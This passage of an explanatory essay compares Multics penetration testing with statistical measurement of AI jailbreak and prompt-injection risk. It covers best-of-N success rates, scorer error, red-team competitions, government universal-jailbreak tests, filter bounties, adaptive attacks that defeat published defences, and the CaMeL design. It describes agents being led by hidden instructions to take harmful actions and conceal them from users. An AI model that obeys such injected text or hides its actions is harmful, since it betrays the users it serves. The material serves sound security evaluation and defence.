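Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, n tests with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

The bound is 3/3,526, or 0.085 per cent, for the subverter's most frequent test and 0.14 per cent for the illegal instructions. Pooling all 69,429 attempts gives a bound of 0.0043 per cent, but this limits only the average across the 22 tests, and a single test could be much worse.

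These bounds are also too optimistic, because the trials were not independent. A broken component usually stays broken until somebody replaces it, so two attempts a minute apart are almost the same trial. Counting hours makes more sense. No failures in 1,100 hours gives an upper bound of 3/1,100 per hour, or one failure every 367 hours. Karger and Schell concluded that the security hardware was reliable. They were probably right, but their data could not rule out about 24 failures in a year of continuous operation.

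A clean test result also applies only to the machine tested. On the 645, the subverter tried 3,083 times to update a counter word without write permission, and the protection never failed. The same test crashed the newer 6180 processor the first time the team logged in. Similarly, a clean test of one version of an AI model is weak evidence about the next.

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. If a developer tries 10,000 prompts and sees no forbidden output, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent. A product that receives a million similar prompts a day could produce up to 300 failures a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the developer would need three million prompts without a failure.

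The word "similar" matters because the rule of three works only when the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that the product will receive. A developer can roughly meet this condition for ordinary users by sampling past traffic, but not for attackers, who don't choose their prompts at random.

### Trying again and again

An attacker whose request fails can simply send it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is one minus the chance that they all fail:

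1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the attacker has a 63 per cent chance of getting through. With 3,000 attempts, that chance rises to 95 per cent. By the rule of three, the number of clean trials a tester needs to rule out a failure rate is also the number of attempts that would very probably exploit it.

The formula is correct for a single request that has the same chance of success on every try, but it can be badly wrong when applied to the average success rate of a set of requests, because some are much harder to get past a model than others. If ten of 100 forbidden requests succeed 1 per cent of the time and the other 90 never succeed, the average success rate is 0.1 per cent, and the formula predicts that 63 per cent of the requests will get through at least once in 1,000 tries each. The actual figure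 would be about 10 per cent, because almost all of the ten would get through and none of the 90 would.

Measuring each request separately avoids that mistake but introduces another. Suppose a request succeeds 0.2 per cent of the time and a tester tries it 100 times. The tester has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success and recording a rate of zero. The formula then predicts that the request will never succeed, although it has an 86 per cent chance of doing so within 1,000 tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues tested this method on 159 harmful requests in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), trying each one 100 times and predicting what share would succeed within 1,000 tries. The predictions were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, and the errors were underestimates.

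The mixture of easy and hard requests also explains why failures fall much more slowly when averaged over many requests than they do for any single one. For a single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Researchers who averaged over many requests instead found a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the remaining failures by the same factor. (Strictly, they tracked the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the share of requests that have not yet succeeded once that share is small.)

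Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that both patterns can hold at once. Easy requests succeed early, after which the average depends on how many very hard ones are left. The curve follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Under mild conditions, the reverse is also true. They checked this against jailbreaking data and found one model, Llama 3 8B, that did not follow a power law. Every request had succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard requests were left to slow the curve.

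Attackers also learn, whereas the formula assumes that the thousandth attempt is no better than the first. A person who notices which wording came closest to working will build on it. The Multics team adapted in this way when it moved its trap door out of a routine that the developers were about to recompile. A success rate measured from repeated blind attempts is likely to underestimate how often such an attacker would succeed. However, a developer who suspends accounts after repeated refusals may stop attackers before they reach 1,000 attempts.

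### When the scorer is wrong

Somebody or something has to decide whether each response counts as a failure. On Multics this was easy, because either the forbidden word of memory had changed or it had not. For AI models, the scorer is often another model, and it makes mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula for the rate that a tester will record on average:

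recorded rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

The hit rate is the share of real failures that the scorer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both fail 50 per cent of the time, and the scorer correctly judges 80 per cent of the responses from each. The recorded failure rates are 60 per cent for the first system and 46 per cent for the second, because the scorer makes more false alarms on the first and misses more failures on the second. In a real case cited in the paper, automated scorers often mistook a safe type of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

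False alarms distort the measured failure rate most when real failures are rare. If a model fails 0.1 per cent of the time and the scorer catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else, the recorded rate is 1.09 per cent, about 11 times too high. With 1,000 attempts at each request, even a model that never failed would almost certainly be recorded as failing at least once on each request.

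A clean result is weaker evidence if the scorer misses failures. If the scorer catches only 60 per cent of them, 10,000 prompts with nothing flagged provide only as much evidence as 6,000 prompts scored without misses. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent, which at a million prompts a day raises the number of possible failures from 300 to 500 a day.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

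Some failures are so rare that a test of practical size will probably not produce one. Researchers can still estimate how often they occur if they assume that the tail (extreme end) of a distribution continues the pattern of the part they can measure.

Feng and colleagues did this for repeated attempts. They assumed that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. One of its parameters, α, describes how many very hard requests there are. After estimating α from a small number of tries, n, they predicted the result of a larger number, N:

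share still unbroken after N tries = share still unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

For example, suppose 40 per cent of requests have resisted 100 tries and α is 0.4. The predicted share still resisting after 1,000 tries is 40 per cent × (1/10)^0.4, or about 16 per cent. In tests on 12 combinations of attack, model and scorer, this method's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method.

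That is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, but the assumed shape of the curve matters more as the extrapolation gets longer. The formula above keeps the exponent α fixed, which Biroli disputes in *Escaping Alignment* (2026). In his model, very hard requests are scarcer than a Beta distribution implies, and the curve gets gradually steeper as the number of attempts grows. If he is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will underestimate the risk from a very persistent attacker. Nine of the 12 predictions by Feng and colleagues were slightly too low, as one would expect if Biroli were right, although the error could have other causes.

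In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous the worst of 100,000 different queries to a product would be. They gave each query an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to it shows the forbidden behaviour. They could often calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words, which let them measure chances far too small to observe by sampling.

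Their method relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample. It works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest.
3. Convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

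Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If the points lie on a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor, two thirds, each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about −2.7, and the worst in 100,000 about −1.8. An exponent of −1.8 is a probability of about 1.7 per cent, so a user who sent that query a few dozen times would have a fair chance of seeing the behaviour, even though the test set had given no visible sign of trouble.

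Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 per cent of cases and too low in 34 per cent. A developer could use them to judge roughly when to worry, but they are not accurate enough to certify a product. Each forecast relies on a line fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual queries can change it a lot.

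The method also requires that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. No method of this kind would detect a keyed trap door, because ordinary queries would produce no pattern from which to extrapolate.

### When two success rates measure different things

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour under a stated procedure and scoring rule. People often quote the rate without the procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this makes many published comparisons meaningless, using a comparison of two jailbreaking methods as their main example.

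Huang and colleagues reported that their own method succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and a rival method on 31 per cent. They generated one response to each request with the rival method but 392 with their own, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success on each try has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The number of tries might therefore explain the entire difference between the two methods.

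Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment. They found that raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, barely changed the average success rate of a single attempt until the temperature became very high. But it did raise the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts, because some requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, even though many others became less likely to succeed.

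They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. This succeeded on 83 per cent of requests, against a reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from different scorers. Still, anyone who claims that a sophisticated attack works should first show that it beats simple repetition.

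Which of two attacks works better can depend on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues compared random changes to the letters of a request with a model trained to write jailbreaks. The random changes did worse on the first attempt but had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth.

The requests themselves may not be harmful, in which case a high success rate is weak evidence about safety. One published test set included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. It also had ten requests about political activities, which its designers had based on companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one of the ten cases, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

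### What one success proves

Honeywell's claim about Multics was a guarantee, so one working attack refuted it, and nobody needed to know how many other attacks had failed.

A claim that an AI model complies with forbidden requests less than 0.1 per cent of the time is statistical. A model that failed at exactly that rate would average three failures in 3,000 prompts, so one failure in a test of that size is no evidence against the claim. Seven failures would be, because such a model would produce seven or more only about 3 per cent of the time. The tester and the developer therefore have to agree in advance on an acceptable failure rate, a source of prompts, a sample size and a scoring rule. Otherwise a critic can treat any failure as a disaster while the developer dismisses it as one of the permitted few.

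The acceptable failure rate depends on the harm, so statistics cannot determine it. One rude reply in 1,000 might be tolerable, but one set of working instructions for a chemical weapon might not be. For harms that severe, developers are often closer to Honeywell's position than talk of rates suggests, because they need to prevent even one successful attack.

A single success can also be useful without refuting anything. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming that measures a rate from red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof" by finding examples of bad behaviour that nobody had thought of. Their criticisms are mostly about measurement. A developer who only wants to know whether a behaviour is possible does not need a random sample.

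Karger and Schell held that testing hardware, like sending in a tiger team, can show flaws but not their absence. One counterexample refutes a guarantee, but successful tests cannot prove it, because it covers every possible input and testers can try only some of them.

When a claim is about a failure rate, testing can support it almost as well as refute it. If 3,000 random prompts produce no failures, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,750 prompts to support the same claim. The 1973 break-in attempts could not have given Honeywell this kind of positive evidence, even if they had all failed. Testing cannot support a claim that the rate is zero, because the 95 per cent upper bound after n prompts without a failure is about 3/n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

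The positive evidence covers a particular population of prompts, however, and an attacker can choose prompts outside it. Almost no ordinary program would have laid out its instructions in the way that triggered the access-check bypass, so the failure rate was close to zero in normal use but 100 per cent for a spy who knew the layout. A failure rate for attacks has to specify the attack, for example as the share of a set of requests that succeed when a particular method makes 1,000 attempts at each.

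### How firm the distinction is

A sceptic could object that language models do not fail at random. Given the same parameters, prompt and seed for the random-number generator, a model should produce the same response every time. Every jailbreak would then be a logical failure whose exact conditions are the prompt and the seed.

Feng and colleagues note that real systems do not behave this neatly, because running a large model in practice is inherently non-deterministic. But even a perfectly repeatable model would have a failure rate, since nobody knows in advance which prompts it will receive or which of them it will fail on. The more important difference is how the failures can be described and repaired. MIT's programmers stopped every self-advancing pointer with one test, because one short rule covered them all. A developer who blocks one failing combination of prompt and seed has not blocked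 the same prompt with another seed, or with one word changed.

Logical and statistical failures differ in degree. Failures are logical to the extent that a short, exact description covers them and one repair removes them.

AI products also have ordinary logical flaws, such as a mail assistant that can open other customers' mailboxes. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that attackers will use whichever weakness is easiest, whether it is in the model or in the code around it. They add that flaws outside AI can also lack a complete fix. One example is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, against which defenders rely on partial patches and extra layers of protection.

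This is a reason to test the parts separately, since a combined success rate would hide the difference. It also suggests a way to make a statistical failure less dangerous. Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them. Suppose the model obeys 1 per cent of hidden instructions to forward mail, but the software refuses to send anything to an address the user has not approved. The model still fails at the same rate, but a stranger receives nothing unless the software also has a flaw.

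The most serious challenge comes from people who study software reliability. A program may be deterministic, but users' inputs reach its faults at unpredictable times, so engineers have long described its failures with rates and probabilities. In *Towards operational measures of computer security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed treating security the same way, by measuring how far a system could be expected to stay free of breaches under particular conditions, including attack. Possible measures included the rate of breaches and the probability of completing a mission without one. They complained that existing security levels at best reflected how extensive a system's safeguards were. The B2 rating that Multics received was one such level.

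Logical flaws can have statistics too. The hours of work it took to find each serious flaw in the two Multics penetration tests are a crude example, with effort in place of time. But those hours depend on the searchers as much as on the system, and once someone had found a flaw, it worked every time. Such data are also scarce. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, had to run a pilot experiment to learn how to collect them.

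Even where the statistical approach works well, testing can support only modest claims. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini, examined what engineers could establish about software that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the requirement behind this work was a failure probability below one in a billion per hour for some safety-critical systems. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would raise the level of dependability engineers could justify, but not by enough.

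AI developers have an advantage here because they can run many copies of a model at once and a prompt takes far less than an hour. If a machine scores the responses, they can realistically test three million prompts, which is enough to support a claim of at most one failure in a million if none of them fails. But the scorer then has to be more reliable than the model. If it wrongly flags one acceptable response in 100,000, it will raise about 30 false alarms in three million prompts, and people will have to check each one before they can report that the run had no failures.

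## Experiments on AI models: how often attacks succeed and whether repairs hold

### Two competitions against AI agents

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their own rules. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by sending email or buying goods. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, held the competition on its website, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Contestants attacked 22 models from eight developers in 44 simulated jobs, without knowing which model they were attacking. An AI model judged their entries, and government experts could review appeals.

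Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded, including at least one against each model. The average success rate per session was 12.7 per cent. Prompt injections, which contestants hid in material that the agent read, succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for requests that came directly from the user.

Gray Swan later held a three-week competition for prompt injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a scoring model checked that its final answer did not reveal it.

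After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts and 8,648 successes, or 3.2 per cent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in about 12,000 attempts, to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in about 19,600. Contestants still got Opus 4.5 to carry out 13 of the 37 harmful actions in the final results, and got Gemini to carry out all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on what a one-turn attack could achieve, because contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to find that out. But the rates average over contestants of very different ability, and a few skilled people influenced the results disproportionately. An expert with the same information would probably succeed more often than the average contestant. The researchers also switched off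 step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made them easier to attack. When they reran successful attacks on one model, Kimi K2, 30 per cent worked with reasoning on and 35 per cent with it off.

### What persistence adds

In the prompt-injection competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts. If the contestants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, the growth would have slowed.

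The 2025 competition measured persistence more directly. Its organisers chose 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models failed on 20 to 60 per cent of forbidden behaviours with one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them with ten different attacks per behaviour. Since every attack had already worked on some model, the result shows what someone with a good collection of attacks can do in a few minutes.

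Newer models do better on tests of this type. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 competitions against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, contestants had written these attacks months before Astra's release and could not adapt them to it. An attacker who could test attacks on Astra directly would probably succeed more often.

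Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 5.7 per cent for chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent for biological weapons, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 1.4 per cent for chemical weapons. A rate of 1.4 per cent is about one success in 70 attempts, which would not deter a patient attacker. That rate is an average, though, and some requests may almost never succeed while others succeed easily.

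### Government tests of safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by the time an expert needs to defeat them. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported finding one for every system it had tested. The answers testers extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

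The effort needed to jailbreak a system has risen sharply in some cases. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public attack that worked on the earlier system, but more than seven hours to invent a new one that worked on the later system. So the later system's developer had closed the known holes. Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI found other recent systems that could still be broken with basic public jailbreaks.

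Protection also varies within a single product. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that getting a model to assist with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers build some filters for one subject only, so a good result on biological weapons may be weak evidence of protection against fraud. AISI also found that general ability, measured by a hard science test, explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

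According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks with tools. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, some of them within hours, according to a summary of the system card by the security vendor Penligent.

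Another test of the same model family had a more reassuring result. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks, but that an attacker could get such help from either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. The two results for GPT-5.6 can both be right, because each test shows only how a model resists that tester's people, methods and budget, and AISI used specialists who had been breaking such systems for years.

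Hours of expert labour may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The time an attack takes by hand doesn't limit an attacker who has a program that automates it.

### Bounties for beating a filter

Some developers offer the public money for defeating a misuse filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an early example, in which Anthropic put filters on the input and output of one of its models and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody won.

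That version of the filters refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic revised them and, in February 2025, opened a public demonstration that challenged people to get past the filters on eight questions. In about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Four of them succeeded on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody beat the filters in the first bounty, but those filters were too strict to sell, so the result is not evidence about the product. The revised system did make attacks difficult, since only four of 339 people got to the end. But bounties pay nothing for unsuccessful attempts, and people with a better use for a working jailbreak have no reason to report it.

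### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it on a fixed list of old attacks. Such tests don't show whether the defence would stop an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly used programs that proposed an attack, observed the defended model's response, and used it to write a better attack. They checked successful attacks by hand to make sure that the attacks had not merely fooled the scorer.

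| How the defence works | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% against each |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter that flags attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
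| A hidden check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The results for MetaSecAlign show how misleading a fixed test can be. Old attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks for agents, succeeded against it 2 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for adaptive attacks on the same benchmark.

Keeping the design of the MELON defence secret gave it only a little protection. The automated attack succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any information about how MELON worked, and 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of it.

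Nasr and colleagues also invited more than 500 people to attack some of the defences. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected subset of scenarios, and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Zhan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that they attacked eight published defences in 2025 and got past each one more than half the time.

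Many of the human contestants succeeded with only limited feedback, so a developer cannot count on fixing these failures by hiding the model's internals. *Beyond Pattern Matching* explains the failures too narrowly when it attributes them to attackers who can see inside the model or learn exactly what a filter blocks.

The experiments show that the near-zero rates do not describe how the defences would fare against a determined opponent, but they do not show that the defences are useless. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers. They gave their own attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much computing power that would take. Their benchmarks also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71 per cent does not prove that it is the best of the 12.

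Adaptive tests are still less common for agents that use the web. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) sets out a procedure that refines the attacks separately for each defence. If a defence raises an alarm, an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm. This rule matters because an alarm is of little use to the victim once the agent has, for example, sent money to the attacker.

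### What retraining and new filters repaired

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can train the model on examples of it or train a filter to recognise it. Whether the repair holds depends on what the next attacker tries. OpenAI's tests of Astra covered the original attacks, variations on them and entirely new ones.

When OpenAI retried old jailbreaks, it found that its earlier fixes had largely held. Systematic variations on established attacks did not produce a working exploit on its cyber benchmark either. But its searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and continued testing. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own testers had the advantage of being able to read the model's reasoning and the internal policies behind the filters.

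The model itself improved substantially. OpenAI reported before the release that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage, because OpenAI builds its fixed jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat earlier models and acknowledges that those models score worse on them as a result. To guard against the possibility that Astra had simply memorised its training attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in the system card's fixed tests from an automated attacker that it had kept out of the training.

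The results on prompt injection suggest that a developer's own test can still overstate how well a repair works. On OpenAI's automated test, the failure rate per attack fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of a success within 15 attempts fell only about threefold, from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. The two tests measure different things, but that alone probably does not explain such a large gap. OpenAI had trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and used GPT-Red again in its internal test, whereas Gray Swan's attacks came from people.

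Stronger safeguards also blocked more legitimate requests. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested Astra's biological safeguards, found that they blocked 82.9 per cent of the requests they should have blocked, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they wrongly blocked 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from about 1 per cent.

It is sometimes unclear whether a repair worked. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them, but a configuration problem in the version it gave AISI prevented AISI from verifying the final version. OpenAI wrote that the final version blocked every severe jailbreak its other outside testers had found. That is useful evidence, but it does not replace a new attempt by the AISI testers who broke the earlier safeguards.

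A developer may also leave a known hole unrepaired. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights (its trained parameters) anyone can download. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on the new one. Attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every dangerous subject FAR.AI tested.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

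Refusal training and filters leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Users of an open-weight model like DeepSeek's can disable the filters and cheaply train away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. An alternative is to delete material on dangerous subjects before training, to keep the knowledge out of the model.

In its 2025 trends report, AISI described early evidence that this can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills while leaving harmless ones intact. It was not yet clear how precise or effective the technique would be in practice. Hacking would probably be hard to prevent this way because it relies on general skill in reading and writing code, which a developer could not remove without ruining the product.

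Filtering may work better where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective but not necessarily durable, because someone with the weights may be able to restore the missing ability through further training. Unlike a jailbreak, this requires data and some technical skill rather than a clever prompt, so only some attackers will be able to do it.

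### Are the flaws unpatchable?

Sinha and colleagues claim that AI systems often contain "unpatchable" bugs. Their main case is the adversarial example, an image with small changes that make a model misidentify it. Researchers have studied these for more than ten years with little progress. Sinha and colleagues compare such flaws to those of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet. The protocol is inherently insecure, but too much depends on it for anyone to replace it.

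OpenAI has repeatedly stopped particular attacks, and the old jailbreaks mostly stayed blocked, so the claim is wrong if it means that developers cannot do this. The claim is much stronger for whole classes of attack. Nobody has found a change that stops all jailbreaks or all prompt injections the way one test at MIT stopped every self-advancing pointer, and OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue" for AI models. For open-weight models, the claim is close to literally true, because the developer cannot patch copies that other people already hold.

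Still, Sinha and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and repeated failures to repair a flaw do not prove that no repair exists. The term "unpatchable" also obscures practical differences. A flaw that takes an expert seven hours to exploit is less dangerous than one that takes ten minutes, even if neither has a complete fix. The evidence supports the term less well than it supports their suggestion that red teams record the general weakness and each specific attack separately, so that a developer can close the entry for an attack without claiming to have removed the weakness.

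### A reference monitor around the model

Karger and Schell proposed redesigning the system around a reference monitor small enough to prove correct, rather than patching it endlessly. In an AI system, that monitor can be ordinary software that stands between the model and its tools. A large model cannot itself be the monitor, because it has billions of parameters and nobody has a precise specification of what it should do.

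*Beyond Pattern Matching* gives a reason to expect this to work better than another filter. It argues that the defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to rely on something the attacker cannot easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. For example, rewording an email doesn't change the fact that it came from a stranger.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a system on this principle, called CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose Jones asks an assistant to find the meeting time in Smith's latest email and send it to Lee. An attacker has hidden an instruction in that email to forward Jones's whole mailbox to a stranger. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

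1. A planning model reads Jones's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches Smith's latest email, extracts the time and sends the time to Lee.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line and fetches the email.
3. The interpreter passes the email to a second model, which has no tools, and asks it for the meeting time. The hidden instruction may fool this model, but all the model can do is return a wrong time.
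4. The interpreter labels the answer with its source and with who may see it. The labels stay attached to anything the program computes from the answer.
5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against written rules. One rule might be that private material may go only to people who already have access to it. If sending the time to Lee would break a rule, the interpreter blocks the email or asks Jones to approve it.

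The stranger never receives the mailbox, because the program has no step that forwards it and the email cannot add one. This defence works even if neither model detects the attack. The labels serve much the same purpose as the classifications that Honeywell added to Multics.

The design comes reasonably close to Anderson's three conditions. Text from the email cannot rewrite the program or the rules. Every use of a tool goes through the interpreter, provided that the developer has left no other route. The interpreter and its rules are far smaller than a model, so people have a realistic chance of checking them. They could still contain logical flaws of the kind the Multics team knew how to look for, such as a missing rule or a label that gets lost.

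On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for a system with no defence. It also exchanged nearly three times as much text with the models, which makes it slower and more expensive. The design cannot handle some useful requests. If Jones says "do whatever Smith asks in this email", the planning model has to read the email to write the steps, but the protection depends on that model not reading it. Someone also has to write the rules, and users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything.

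Five of CaMeL's ten designers later helped break the 12 defences, which did not include CaMeL. The case for CaMeL is mainly an argument from its design, which is the sort of evidence Karger and Schell wanted. But a team of outsiders with time and a reward might still find places where the code does not match the design.

CaMeL also does not prevent several serious harms. It treats the user as trusted, so it does not stop Jones from asking for instructions for a weapon. The harm is in the text of the answer, so the interpreter has no tool call to block. Only the model's training or a filter can stop it, and both sometimes fail. A hidden instruction can still make the assistant give Jones a false summary of an email, because the interpreter can track where a sentence came from but cannot check whether it is true.

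This is an important limit on the comparison with Multics. The Air Force worried about a malicious user who wanted other people's files, and conventional access controls can handle that threat in an AI product too, if they prevent the assistant from opening files that the user may not see. Multics never faced the threat of a user who wants dangerous knowledge from the model itself, because its supervisor contained no secrets that a user could extract by asking questions.

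### How the results compare with the Multics record

In the AI experiments, repairs usually stopped the attacks that testers had reported, but competent testers who came back usually found others. Multics evaluators found the same in 1984, after a decade of repairs. Successful attacks also took surprisingly little skilled labour in both cases. AISI spent six hours on GPT-5.5, and the Air Force team spent 30 man-hours on the Multics argument validator, although the two figures may not cover the same stages of work.

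Unlike the attacks on Multics, attacks on AI models transfer between rival products. The Air Force team could rehearse at Rome and attack at MIT because both sites ran Multics on the same type of processor. None of its attacks would have worked on GCOS, another operating system. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model in their competition and on two others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, most of which were built by different companies. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

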